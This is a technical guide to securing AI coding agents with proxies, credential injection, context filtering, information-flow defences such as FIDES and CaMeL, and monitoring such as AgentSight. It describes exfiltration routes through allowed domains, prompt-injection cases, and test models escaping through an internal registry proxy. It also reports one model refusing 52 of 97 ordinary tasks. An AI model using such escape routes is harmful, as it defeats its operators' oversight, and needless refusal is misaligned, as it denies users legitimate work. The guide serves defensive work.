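Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might be able to reach servers outside the allowlist, because the built-in proxy accepts the hostname the program supplies. It advises teams that need a stronger guarantee to connect their own inspecting proxy.

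Inspecting a web request is most useful for seeing its method. GET fetches something, while methods such as POST or DELETE send or change something. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting for Codex in the cloud that permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally change nothing. Codex on a developer's machine has a similar mode called `limited`. According to *Codex CLI Network Proxy* (2026), that mode also turns off SOCKS5, a protocol that can carry any kind of connection, because the proxy cannot tell whether an encrypted SOCKS5 connection only reads data.

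Such a limit would allow the payments agent's downloads from the registry, which use GET. It would block some other harmless work, since Git uses POST even to download code over HTTPS. It also cannot stop every leak, because a GET request can carry a small amount of data in its URL.

To read encrypted traffic, the proxy has to impersonate the destination. It shows the program a certificate from its own certificate authority (CA), which the team installs in the sandbox so that programs accept the certificate. Anyone who obtained the CA's private key could impersonate any website to those programs. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that rents out sandboxes, limits this risk by creating a new CA for each one. Its *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) states that each CA's private key stays in a process outside the sandbox.

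Inspection can also break programs that keep their own list of trusted certificate authorities, because they reject the proxy's certificate. The Go tools that already have certificate trouble on a Mac may need `enableWeakerNetworkIsolation` to work behind an inspecting proxy, so the team gives up some isolation to gain inspection.

Decryption also reduces privacy, because the proxy handles source code, customer records and login tokens in readable form. If it logs full requests, the log contains them too. The payments team could reasonably use only a hostname check for the registry, and decrypt traffic only to services where a rule about methods or paths would make a difference.

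### Name lookups, local networks and sockets

A list of allowed websites doesn't cover every way data can leave a sandbox. Before npm can connect to `registry.npmjs.org`, something has to look up that name's IP address. The answer comes from a name server that the payments team may not control, and an allowed name could point to a machine inside the company's network.

Codex's proxy looks up each hostname first, and blocks the request if the lookup fails or returns an address that isn't public. OpenAI calls this a best-effort check, because the answer could change between the lookup and the connection. It recommends further limits at a lower level of the network for teams that have to expect hostile name servers. A lookup also sends the hostname to an outside server, which is another reason to let the proxy do all lookups and give the sandbox no access to a name server.

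The developer's own machine and the office network need separate rules. They may contain databases and administration pages that require no password because only colleagues can reach them. With its proxy on, Codex blocks local and private addresses by default, even under a wildcard rule that allows every public site. If the payments tests use a database on the developer's laptop, they will fail until the team adds an exact entry for it. The broader setting, `allow_local_binding`, would also open the rest of the local network.

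A rented cloud server usually has a metadata service, a local address where programs can ask for the server's own credentials. An agent on that server could use it to get cloud access without reading any secret files. NVIDIA tells users never to add this address to a network policy. LangChain, which makes tools for building agents, also blocks the address in its sandboxes, although the sandboxes allow web requests to any public site by default. They also permit direct connections to databases and over SSH. A rule about web methods and paths doesn't affect those connections, so a team using these sandboxes has to restrict them separately.

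Unix domain sockets bypass the network altogether. Besides the Docker socket, Windows developers have to consider the socket that WSL2 uses to start Windows programs from Linux. Claude Code's sandbox blocks this socket, so the agent's commands cannot start Windows programs, which would run outside the sandbox. Codex's proxy allows only the sockets the user lists.

The harness may also have tools with their own network connections. Codex can search the web while its commands are offline, because the search tool doesn't use the sandbox's network. By default, the tool gets results from an index that OpenAI maintains. It fetches live pages only if the user turns on live search or runs Codex with full access. The index reduces exposure to pages that somebody has planted for agents, but OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted.

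### Installing first and then going offline

The payments agent needs the registry mainly at the start of the job. Once npm has installed the dependencies, the agent can edit code and run most tests without network access.

The cloud version of Codex that OpenAI built in May 2025 ran in a container that already held the user's code and dependencies, and it switched off internet access after setup, before the model started work (OpenAI, 2025). As of June 2026, OpenAI's documentation still describes a setup phase with network access and an agent phase that runs offline by default, though users can enable internet access for an environment. Secrets are available only during setup, and Codex removes them before the agent starts. *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case*, a guide by the security company PromptArmor, describes the same network default.

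Users can now turn on internet access for the agent phase and restrict it by domain and method, so the 2025 arrangement is a setting they can change. A team that turns on access for one awkward project should check that it has not copied those environment settings to other projects.

Cloudflare lets developers build phases themselves, by replacing a running sandbox's network policy. This version of its example uses the payments project's registry:

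```ts
// Setup: only the package registry is reachable
await sandbox.setOutboundHandler("allowHosts", {
  allowedHostnames: ["registry.npmjs.org"],
});
await sandbox.exec("npm install");

// Agent phase: refuse all web requests
await sandbox.setOutboundHandler("noHttp");
```

`allowHosts` and `noHttp` are functions the developer wrote earlier in the program. `allowHosts` forwards requests to the listed hosts, and `noHttp` refuses all requests.

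The setup phase still carries some risk, because the dependencies' install scripts run while the network is open. In Codex, they may also run while the environment's secrets are available. A malicious library could do damage before the agent reads the bug report. The payments team should therefore leave the live key out of the setup secrets and install only library versions it has already chosen.

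Phases also suit some tasks better than others. Fixing the refund bug probably requires no new libraries, but an agent adding a feature might find halfway through that it needs one, and it would then have to stop and ask for another setup phase. A short allowlist that stays in force throughout is more practical for that kind of work.

### What an allowed service can do

An allowlist entry for a server permits everything that server offers. The npm registry accepts uploads as well as downloads, so a command with a registry account could publish a package there. GitHub hosts public repositories and comment pages alongside the library the agent needs to download. Anthropic gives `github.com` as an example of a domain broad enough to let data out.

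An outside researcher reported that data could leave Claude Cowork through Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs to function. The proxy had checked the destination correctly, so Anthropic now recommends treating each entry on a list of allowed destinations as a grant of capabilities. It also added a second proxy that accepts requests to the API only if they carry the token issued to that Cowork session. This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers.

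Ready-made allowlists make this harder to keep track of. OpenAI's "Common dependencies" preset for cloud Codex contains about 70 domains, including `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. It saves the trial and error of finding out which servers a build needs. PromptArmor says the preset leaves several ways for data to get out, and that researchers have demonstrated some of them. PromptArmor works in AI security and has an interest in finding such gaps, but the list itself shows that the preset can allow more access than a project needs. The payments project needs only one domain, so the other 70 or so would give its agent capabilities that nobody asked for.

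A company can narrow the grant by running its own copy of the registry that serves only approved packages, so the agent never contacts the public one. That copy becomes part of the boundary and needs the same care as the rest. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that models being tested with reduced safeguards had reached the open internet through an internal proxy for package registries, the only service their isolated environment allowed. A team running such a server should install security updates promptly and restrict the server's own network access, so that taking control of it does not give unrestricted internet access.

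### Keeping real keys outside the sandbox

Some of the agent's work requires a login. It needs access to GitHub to read the bug report and an account at the payment provider to test a refund. Putting a key in the sandbox is the simplest method, but any program there can read it and a mistake could expose it.

Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) compares this with two alternatives. The agent can hold an identity token and exchange it for short-lived access, but many services don't support such exchanges. With credential injection, a proxy outside the sandbox adds the key to each request. Cloudflare recommends credential injection and also sells it, but its objections to the other methods are reasonable. For example, a stolen token still works until it expires.

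Docker's *Manage credentials* reduces the proxy's work to three decisions, which look like this for a request to the payment provider:

1. The proxy decides whether the request matches a configured service. Here the host is the provider's.
2. It selects the header to write. A header is a labelled line at the top of a web request, and one of them normally carries the key.
3. It fetches the value from storage on the host, writes it into the header and sends the request.

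The provider receives an ordinary authenticated request. If the agent prints every variable in its environment, the log and the context contain only a placeholder for the credential.

| Product | What the sandbox holds | Where the real key is | How the team can restrict its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare outbound Workers | Nothing; the program sends a plain request | The settings of a small program outside the sandbox | Any condition the team writes in JavaScript |
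| Nono | A "phantom" credential for each tool call | The system keychain, a password manager or Kubernetes | Rules on method and path for each service |
| Strands Box | A placeholder token | The network gateway adds it on the way out | Dogwood rules, including limits on rate and spending |

Cloudflare's outbound Workers can give each sandbox a different key. If the team replaces a key, the next request uses the new one without a restart. Help Net Security reports that Nono's proxy adds the key only to requests for the approved service. It also reports that the Strands Box gateway signs calls to AWS itself, because they need a cryptographic signature instead of a key in a header. Strands Agents, the AWS team behind Strands Box, has since announced a Linux version that includes the credential protection.

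Claude Code's web version uses a Git proxy. The sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with this proxy. When the agent pushes changes, the proxy checks the credential and confirms that the push goes to the permitted branch, then attaches the real GitHub token, as Anthropic explains. This closes a gap in the payments policy, whose `git push` rule depends on the wording of the command. The proxy refuses a push to the wrong branch even if a script makes it.

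Injection can still fail or expose credentials. Docker's proxy adds keys only to encrypted requests, and it forwards unencrypted ones with any credential the program supplied. A Docker setting called `passthrough` sends real login tokens into the sandbox, which injection is meant to prevent. A service may repeat the key in its reply. fnox, an open-source tool that injects secrets, checks for this and replaces the key before the reply reaches the program. Its documentation warns against wildcards in the rule for a key, because fnox sends the real key to every host that matches.

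The proxy must be able to read a request to write a header into it, so injection creates the same trust and compatibility problems as inspection. Injection also keeps the keys in one place, so a flaw in the proxy could expose every credential it manages, while a leak from a single sandbox would expose only that sandbox's credentials.

Injection does not limit where other data can go. Vercel, a web hosting company, points out that its injection rules also work with open internet access. An agent in such a sandbox cannot leak the payment key, but it could still send the company's source code or customer exports to any server.

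### Limits on what a hidden key can do

An agent can misuse a key it has never seen. Suppose the proxy holds the live key and adds it to every request to the payment provider. The payments agent writes a test that issues a refund, the proxy authenticates the request, and a real customer receives money. The key has not leaked, but the damage is the same as if the agent had read it from `secrets.env`.

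The proxy therefore needs to check the request before it adds the key. This rule for Cloudflare's outbound Workers lets the agent look up existing refunds and nothing else. The address is invented:

```ts
class PaymentsSandbox extends Sandbox {
  static outboundByHost = {
    "api.provider.example": (request, env, ctx) => {
      const path = new URL(request.url).pathname;
      if (request.method !== "GET" || !path.startsWith("/refunds/")) {
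        return new Response("Only refund lookups are allowed",
                            { status: 403 });
      }
      const headers = new Headers(request.headers);
      headers.set("authorization", `Bearer ${env.PROVIDER_KEY}`);
      return fetch(request, { headers });
    }
  };
}
```

A request to create a refund uses POST, so it gets an error and never reaches the provider. Nono's source code on Docs.rs also checks a request's method and path against the rules, and refuses and records a forbidden request, before it looks at the phantom credential. fnox requires the domain, method, path and header to match before it replaces the placeholder.

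Rules that check only a request's method and path cannot distinguish a refund of $5 from one of $5,000, because the amount is in the body of the request. A customer-service agent that issues refunds therefore needs a rule about amounts. Strands Box can apply such a rule at its gateway, for example a cap of $100 a day, but the cap does not count spending with the same key outside the gateway.

If the provider offers keys with restricted permissions, the team should start by using one. A key that can only read refunds can't issue them, even if the proxy has a bug or somebody copies the key to another machine. Cloudflare recommends writing such limits in the proxy mainly for services whose own permissions are too coarse.

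For the refund bug, the payments team can give the proxy a key for the provider's test system, where refunds move no real money, and keep the live key off any machine where the agent runs. The agent can then create as many test refunds as it needs to find the missing cent.

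## Filtering what the agent can see

An egress proxy can keep the payment key out of the sandbox, but the output of an ordinary test run may still contain a key or a customer's details. Context filtering removes, masks or withholds such material before it enters the model's context. This protects the data, because a model cannot repeat what it never received. It can also protect the agent from planted instructions. A team can withhold material in four places.

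| Material | Component that withholds it | What the agent gets instead |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The sandbox, when it sets up the agent's folders | A file system in which those files do not exist |
| Tools | The harness, when it assembles the context | A shorter list of tools |
| Secrets and personal data in tool results | A filter between the tool and the model | The same text with placeholders |
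| Untrusted text | The harness, which stores the text elsewhere | The name of a variable that holds the text |

### Leaving out files and tools

If a policy denies access to `secrets.env`, the agent may still see the name in a folder listing, try to open the file and spend several steps on the error. If the sandbox never mounts the file, the agent doesn't see the name there. Strands Agents' *Reduced cost, better isolation, and more resilience* describes Strands Shell, which builds a virtual file system from the folders a developer lists. In its demonstration, the agent sees two folders, one with a read-only copy of a dataset and one for output. The payments team could mount only the source code, tests and package files.

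A missing file can still confuse the agent. If the tests load `secrets.env` at startup, they will fail, and an agent that doesn't know why the file is missing may create a new one. A line in the project's instructions can explain why the file is missing.

Similarly, the model is unlikely to call a refund tool that the harness doesn't list. The harness should also refuse calls to unlisted tools, in case the model guesses a name. However, a script may still reach the same service over the network.

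*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) compared hiding unneeded tools with other defences. At the start of each task, a model chose the tools that the task required, and the harness hid the rest. Successful prompt injections fell from 152 to 20. Hiding tools can't stop an injection that misuses a tool the task needs, which may explain some of the remaining 20. A team could instead write a list of tools for each kind of job. This would avoid relying on a model's choice, but the team would have to know in advance which tools the job requires.

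### Masking a test log

Suppose somebody has copied a real order into the payments project's test data, and a failing test prints the order along with its own settings:

```
FAIL  refund is correct to the cent
  order:     2026100700004417
  expected:  19.99
  received:  19.98
  customer:  Ana Ruiz, ana.ruiz@example.com
  note:      Ms Ruiz asked for this refund by phone
  PROVIDER_KEY=live_EXAMPLE_7Qm2xT
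```

Before the harness adds this output to the context, a filter applies four rules. It replaces email addresses, the name in the customer field and the value of any setting whose name ends in `KEY`. It also replaces any run of 16 digits, because most payment cards have 16-digit numbers. The model receives this version:

```
FAIL  refund is correct to the cent
  order:     CARD_NUMBER_REMOVED
  expected:  19.99
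  received:  19.98
  customer:  NAME_REMOVED, EMAIL_REMOVED
  note:      Ms Ruiz asked for this refund by phone
  PROVIDER_KEY=SECRET_REMOVED
```

The filter missed the customer's surname in the note because no rule covers free text. It also needlessly removed the order number. This makes the bug harder to fix, because the agent needs that number to find the order in the test data.

The order number is the easier problem. Card numbers end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, and this order number fails the check, so a rule that tested the check digit would leave it alone. For the surname, the filter could search the whole output for any name in the customer field. That would catch "Ruiz" here, but it would miss a relative's name or a street address. For the key, the filter could search the output for the exact value held in the company's secret store. That would find the key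 under any label, but not if a program printed it in an encoded form.

Placeholders can preserve some of the meaning of the data they replace. If the filter always writes `CUSTOMER_1` for the same person, the agent can tell that two failures involve the same customer.

Masking changes only what the model receives. The test process still has the real values, and the harness must mask its stored logs separately. The filter must also cover every tool, because the tests might save the same output to a file that the agent can open. If the team tested with an invented customer and a test key, this log would contain nothing to mask.

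### How FIDES keeps untrusted text from the planning model

Pattern rules cannot reliably remove planted instructions, because these can take any form. FIDES, a research system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, instead keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. It uses information-flow control, which labels data by its origin and restricts where it may go. Unlike ActPlane, FIDES can label a single value, such as the body of one email.

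Each value gets an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. When a tool or model combines two values *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both were trusted. Its permitted readers are the people who may read both:

readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Priya, Ben and Carla may read a bug report, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read a customer record, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

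Suppose a developer asks the agent to summarise bug report 212 and post the summary in the payments team's channel. Anyone can file a bug report, so its text is untrusted.

1. FIDES labels the developer's request as trusted. The planning model, which chooses the tool calls, reads the request and asks for the report.
2. The tool returns the report with an untrusted label. Adding the text to the context would make the whole context untrusted, so FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name, `#read_issue_0`.
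3. The planning model asks a second model, the quarantined model, to summarise the variable. The quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. FIDES stores its answer in another untrusted variable, `#query_llm_0`.
4. The planning model requests a call to `send_message`, with the payments channel as recipient and `#query_llm_0` as the message.
5. The policy engine checks the labels. In this example, the policy requires that the decision to send and the choice of recipient come from a trusted context, and that everyone in the channel may read the report. If the call passes, FIDES inserts the summary and sends it.

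A planted instruction in the report can't add a tool call, because the planning model never reads it. But it can still corrupt the summary, for example by making the quarantined model return an empty one. Costa and colleagues suggest requiring trusted arguments where a corrupted summary would matter.

Some tasks depend on the content of a text, such as "assign the report to our team if it concerns refunds". The planning model can open the variable that holds the text, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policy engine refuses consequential actions. Or it can ask the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers. A choice among *k* answers carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. A policy can therefore allow the planning model to act on the answer.

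That limit applies to each answer separately. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model would see nothing of its environment if all its observations were hidden in variables, so the adapted version lets it read yes-or-no values. An unlimited number of these answers could eventually reveal everything hidden, so this version also limits the number of calls.

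### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, also separates a planning model from a quarantined one. Both systems build on a two-model pattern that Willison described in 2023. In CaMeL, the planning model has to produce the whole plan before any tool runs. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the process:

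1. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools and environment. It writes a Python program for the task.
2. An interpreter runs the program. Tool results go into the program's variables, which the planning model never sees.
3. When the task requires understanding untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and which other values it depends on.
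5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments and their origins against the security policy.

For the bug report, the program might look like this:

```python
report  = read_issue(number=212)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this report", report)
send_message(channel="payments", text=summary)
```

If a program contains an `if` statement, untrusted text can determine which branch runs, but it cannot add a new action. FIDES is more flexible because its planning model chooses each step after the previous one has run and can read a variable's contents if necessary.

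CaMeL suits the refund bug less well than the summary, because an agent can hardly write a program that fixes a bug before reading the failing test and the code. With FIDES, the team could label its source code as trusted and hide only outside material, such as bug reports and library documentation. Even then, test output can mix the team's messages with text from a library, and FIDES treats the combined output as untrusted.

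### The 2025 results on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. Costa and colleagues ran its 97 ordinary tasks, then paired each task with every planted instruction for the same environment. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and averaged the results over five runs. The last four columns give the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

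| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The label checks alone stopped every injection, but an ordinary agent could do little once it had read untrusted text. FIDES recovered some of that lost ability, completing an average of 50% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent with checks and 84% for the one with no protection. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

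The counts of zero successful injections depend on accurate labels, which were easy to assign in this test. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of field as untrusted if the benchmark planted an instruction in it, but a company has to label fields without knowing where an attack will appear. They also reviewed AgentDojo's scoring by hand and excluded all three injections it had counted as successful against FIDES with checks. They say such misjudged cases involved a blocked tool, an action that the policy permits, or altered text that didn't affect the agent's actions.

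*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completes 67% of tasks on AgentDojo. Tallam and Miller work for a security company and are repeating other researchers' published result. The figure doesn't show that CaMeL outperforms FIDES, because the underlying models and policies may differ.

### What later tests found

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models in October 2026. They also made AgentDojo harder by having a main agent delegate work to specialised agents, such as one for email and one for files. For each model and each defence, they ran 949 tasks that contained a planted instruction. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

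| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL inside each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When CaMeL ran inside each agent, the few attacks that got past it succeeded because untrusted data from one agent became part of the instructions to another. The extended version sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels attached to the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without security policies, so their experiments tested only the separation of the plan from the data. They also acknowledge that the interpreter can miss some dependencies, such as when a value changes only because an untrusted condition was false.

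Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had low rates without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that newer models no longer need it, because attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested in a large public competition. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks when there was no attack, so its results are weak evidence of how it would handle normal work.

CaMeL still reduces the number of tasks agents complete. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, using CaMeL inside each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Extending it across agents lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

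In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are unfair to the protected agents. In real products, an unprotected agent usually needs a person's approval before any consequential action, while benchmarks let it act freely. They therefore measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* human approvals. A protected agent can skip the approval when an action satisfies the label policy.

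By this count, even basic label checks reduced approvals on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without lowering the completion rate. Kolluri and colleagues then built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planning model is given the policies and can plan around them. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when no approvals were available, and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

Prudentia can also prompt the user to mark a piece of text as trustworthy. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate actions. But a user who overlooks an instruction planted in that email has also approved whatever follows from it. The benchmark doesn't measure this risk, because Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals on tasks without attacks and assumed that the user would grant them.

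### Context Kubernetes and company-wide knowledge

A company also has to decide which of its documents, records and messages each employee's agent may use. *Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) proposes declaring these permissions in policy files, one for each area of the business. The name refers to Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines according to a written description. Under the proposal, an agent asks for information by subject, and a router chooses the area to search. A permission engine then removes items the agent's role may not read, and another component withholds outdated items.

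This shortened policy adapts Mouzouni's example to the payments company:

```yaml
kind: ContextDomain
metadata:
  name: payments
spec:
  access:
    roles:
      - role: payments-developer
        read: ["bug-reports/*", "manuals/*"]
    agentPermissions:
      read: autonomous
      write:
        default: soft-approval
      execute:
        send-external-email: strong-approval
        issue-refund: excluded
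```

With `soft-approval`, the user confirms the action in the agent's own interface. `strong-approval` requires a separate login factor, through a channel the agent can't read or write to. The agent can't request an `excluded` action.

Mouzouni's central rule is that an agent's permissions must be a strict subset of its user's:

*P*(agent) ⊂ *P*(user)

The user must be able to do at least one thing that the agent cannot. For actions that both may take, the agent's approval requirement must be at least as strict as the user's. The permission engine checks this at registration and rejects any agent with the same permissions as its user. The rule can still allow far too much access. A developer who can read every customer export could register an agent that can also read them all, as long as the agent lacks some other permission the developer has.

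Mouzouni tested a prototype on invented data for a ten-person consulting firm, with 12 files and 200 queries. The paper's claim of "zero unauthorized context deliveries" rests on seven test cases. In the comparison that used all 200 queries, the full system leaked 307 items, retrieval with no controls leaked 375, and a simple filter that checked each document against the user's role leaked none. Mouzouni attributes the full system's leaks to a feature that shares information between business areas. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that a routing mistake cannot expose unauthorised material, unless the two tests define a leak differently.

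The full system blocked all five simulated attacks, one more than the simple filter. In the additional attack, an agent tried to email confidential prices. The system stopped it by requiring strong approval for the email, without needing to recognise the prices.

Mouzouni also used a model checker, a program that explores the possible states of a simplified design. It examined 4.6 million states and found none in which the system served expired content or kept answering requests after the permission engine had failed. As of April 2026, Mouzouni had formally specified the subset rule but not checked it, and nobody had used the prototype in a real organisation. A payments company would do better to start with the simple document filter, which Mouzouni also recommends as a minimum.

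### Fixed rules and classifiers

A list of mounted folders, the 16-digit rule and a label check are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same result. They can be wrong, as with the missing order number, but a developer can reproduce the mistake and correct the rule. A classifier is a model that judges whether a text contains, for example, personal data or a planted instruction. It might recognise the surname in the customer note, which no rule covered, but it will also make some mistakes on texts that nobody has tested.

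Small error rates add up over a long session. If a classifier misses a proportion *p* of harmful items, and its errors are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* items gets through is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a classifier misses 1% of harmful items, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is about 63%. If it also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless tool results, a session with 300 of them has a 95% chance of at least one needless block.

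A classifier's errors are often related. If it doesn't recognise a payment provider's key format, it may miss the key in every log, so testing it on 100 similar logs reveals little more than testing it on one. Attackers can also try many wordings and keep one that works, so the miss rate for their texts may be much higher than the average.

Some systems use a deterministic check to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. In Context Kubernetes, a language model chose the correct business area for 75% of queries, compared with 63% for keyword rules. The permission engine doesn't rely on that choice, so by design a wrong one should return irrelevant documents but not forbidden ones. Costa and colleagues mention an arrangement in which the check does depend on a model, because a classifier can change a document's label from untrusted to trusted. They warn that relying on such judgements can weaken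 the guarantee, since the check will let a planted instruction through if the classifier wrongly marks the document as trusted.

### When hiding data causes other mistakes

An agent that lacks relevant information may guess. One AgentDojo task asks an agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, so the agent judged a transaction suspicious by its large amount and changed the password. AgentDojo counted this as a success, and the action broke no policy. In the payments project, an agent that can't see the order number might pick the wrong order from the test data and change code that was already correct.

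Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's task failures happened because the planning model had committed to a program before seeing any data. In some AssetOpsBench tasks, a specialised agent couldn't find records for the requested machine or dates and returned similar records instead. The main agent's planning model never saw the reply, so its program continued with the wrong records.

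Costa and colleagues turned off the label checks, which refuse actions, to measure how much hiding data alone reduces task completion. FIDES's completion rate was 23.7 percentage points lower than the ordinary agent's with GPT-4o, but only 6.3 points lower with o1, because o1 was better at working with variables it could not read. The second model also adds delay. Tallam and Miller estimate that checking ten emails can add more than ten seconds, but they base this on the speed of GPT-4, a much older model.

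There is also evidence that showing an agent less can help. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that stored memories and instructions compete for scarce context space. Strands Agents tested a context manager that moves large tool results to outside storage, leaves a short preview in the context and summarises old messages. It reports that on code investigation tasks, costs fell by 55% and accuracy rose from 68% to 98%. These are the developer's own figures, and the announcement leaves the method to a later post.

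The findings are compatible because the agent in the Strands demonstration can still open the stored results when the preview isn't enough, while FIDES and CaMeL withhold untrusted text even when the task depends on it. The Strands figures therefore support removing clutter from the context, but they don't show that an agent works better without information it needs.

The payments team can hide the live key and the customer exports with little effect on the agent's work, because fixing the refund bug requires neither. If the tests need customer records, the team can supply invented ones that include amounts known to cause rounding errors. Placeholders should name the kind of data the filter removed, so that the agent can ask for it instead of guessing. The team could measure how much a filter hinders the agent by giving it a dozen bugs that the team has already fixed, with the filter on and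 then off, and comparing the number of correct fixes.

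## Recording and monitoring what the agent does

An agent with tight permissions and a filtered context can still do something its operators did not expect, and they then need to find out what happened. Suppose the payments agent runs the test suite and, three seconds later, the proxy blocks a connection to an unfamiliar server. The harness's log shows only that the agent ran `npm test` and that the tests passed, so the team needs records from other parts of the system to explain the connection.

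### Four places to collect records

| Source | What its records contain | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The user's request, the model's responses, each tool call and its result | Processes that a command starts, and the files those processes open |
| Policy engine | Each action it checked, its decision and the rule behind the decision | Actions that never reach the engine, and the outcome of those it allowed |
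| Egress proxy | The time and destination of each connection, plus the method and path if the proxy decrypts traffic | Work on local files, and the reason for a connection |
| Kernel | Process starts, file access and connections by the agent's commands and all their child processes | The purpose of an action, and anything that happens inside a remote service |

The team can combine these sources only if their records share some fields. This is a minimal record of the refused connection, with an invented server name:

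```json
{
  "id": "e5",
  "time": "2026-10-07T14:03:10.1Z",
  "session": "refund-fix-31",
  "parent": "e4",
  "action": "connect",
  "resource": "reports.example",
  "policy_version": "a41c9e",
  "decision": "deny",
  "result": "connection failed"
}
```

`parent` gives the `id` of the event that led to this one. `policy_version` identifies the policy in force at the time. Claude Code merges settings from several files, so the identifier should cover the merged settings.

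### Reconstructing one test run

With records from all four sources, the team can put the test run in order:

| Event | Time | Source | What happened | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 14:03:07.1 | Harness | The model requested `npm test` | The developer's request |
| e2 | 14:03:07.2 | Policy engine | An allow rule matched, so the call could run | e1 |
| e3 | 14:03:07.4 | Kernel | The process `npm test` started | e2 |
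| e4 | 14:03:09.8 | Kernel | A test script started `node tools/send-report.js` | e3 |
| e5 | 14:03:10.1 | Proxy | A connection to `reports.example` failed, because no rule permits that server | e4 |
| e6 | 14:03:21.0 | Harness | The tests finished and passed | e1 |

The process in e4 did not appear in the tool call. Without the kernel's record, the team would see only a refused connection and a successful test run three seconds apart, and could only guess that they were related. A proxy often can't identify which process opened a connection, so another program may have to fill in the parent of e5 by matching the connection to the kernel's records.

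The team opens `send-report.js` and finds that a colleague wrote it two years ago to upload test results to a service the company no longer uses. The script ignores errors, so the tests passed anyway. The records were enough to find the right file, but the team had to read the code to learn that the script was harmless.

Recording the policy version can help explain why the same action had different outcomes on different days. Gertler and colleagues propose that a harness record its full configuration when a run begins, each important change during the run, and its configuration at the end. For each change, the record would include who requested it, who authorised it and whether anyone reversed it. They note that Claude Code doesn't produce such records, although people can partly reconstruct them from its session logs and permission events.

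### How AgentSight links model traffic to kernel events

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, present a Linux tool that builds much of this chain automatically. Like ActPlane, it uses eBPF, but it only observes. It works in four steps:

1. One eBPF program attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt traffic in libraries such as OpenSSL. It copies the text that the agent sends to the model and the text that comes back, with no change to the harness.
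2. Another records process starts, file opens and network connections. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes that do not descend from the agent.
3. A correlation engine links the two streams. It looks at which process started which, at events within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model response, and at matching text, such as a command that appears in both the response and a system call.
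4. A second language model reads the combined trace, with instructions to act as a security analyst. It returns an explanation and a confidence score.

In the payments example, the engine could link `npm test` to the model's response by text and timing. Neither would work for `send-report.js`, which does not appear in any response and started 2.7 seconds later. The engine would still connect it to the agent because it descends from the test process.

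Zheng and colleagues measured the overhead with Claude Code on three jobs:

| Job | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average is 2.9%. Zheng and colleagues ran each job three times but don't report how much the runs varied. Model response times vary between runs, so a difference of about a second on a 23-second job could be partly due to chance. The paper gives no figures for the cost or delay of the second model's analysis.

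The paper's evidence for detection is three case studies. In the first, a planted instruction led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task. In the second, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same incorrect arguments, and the second model identified the loop. In the third, six agents working on one repository produced 3,153 events after merging. The trace showed that some agents were waiting for others or competing for locked files.

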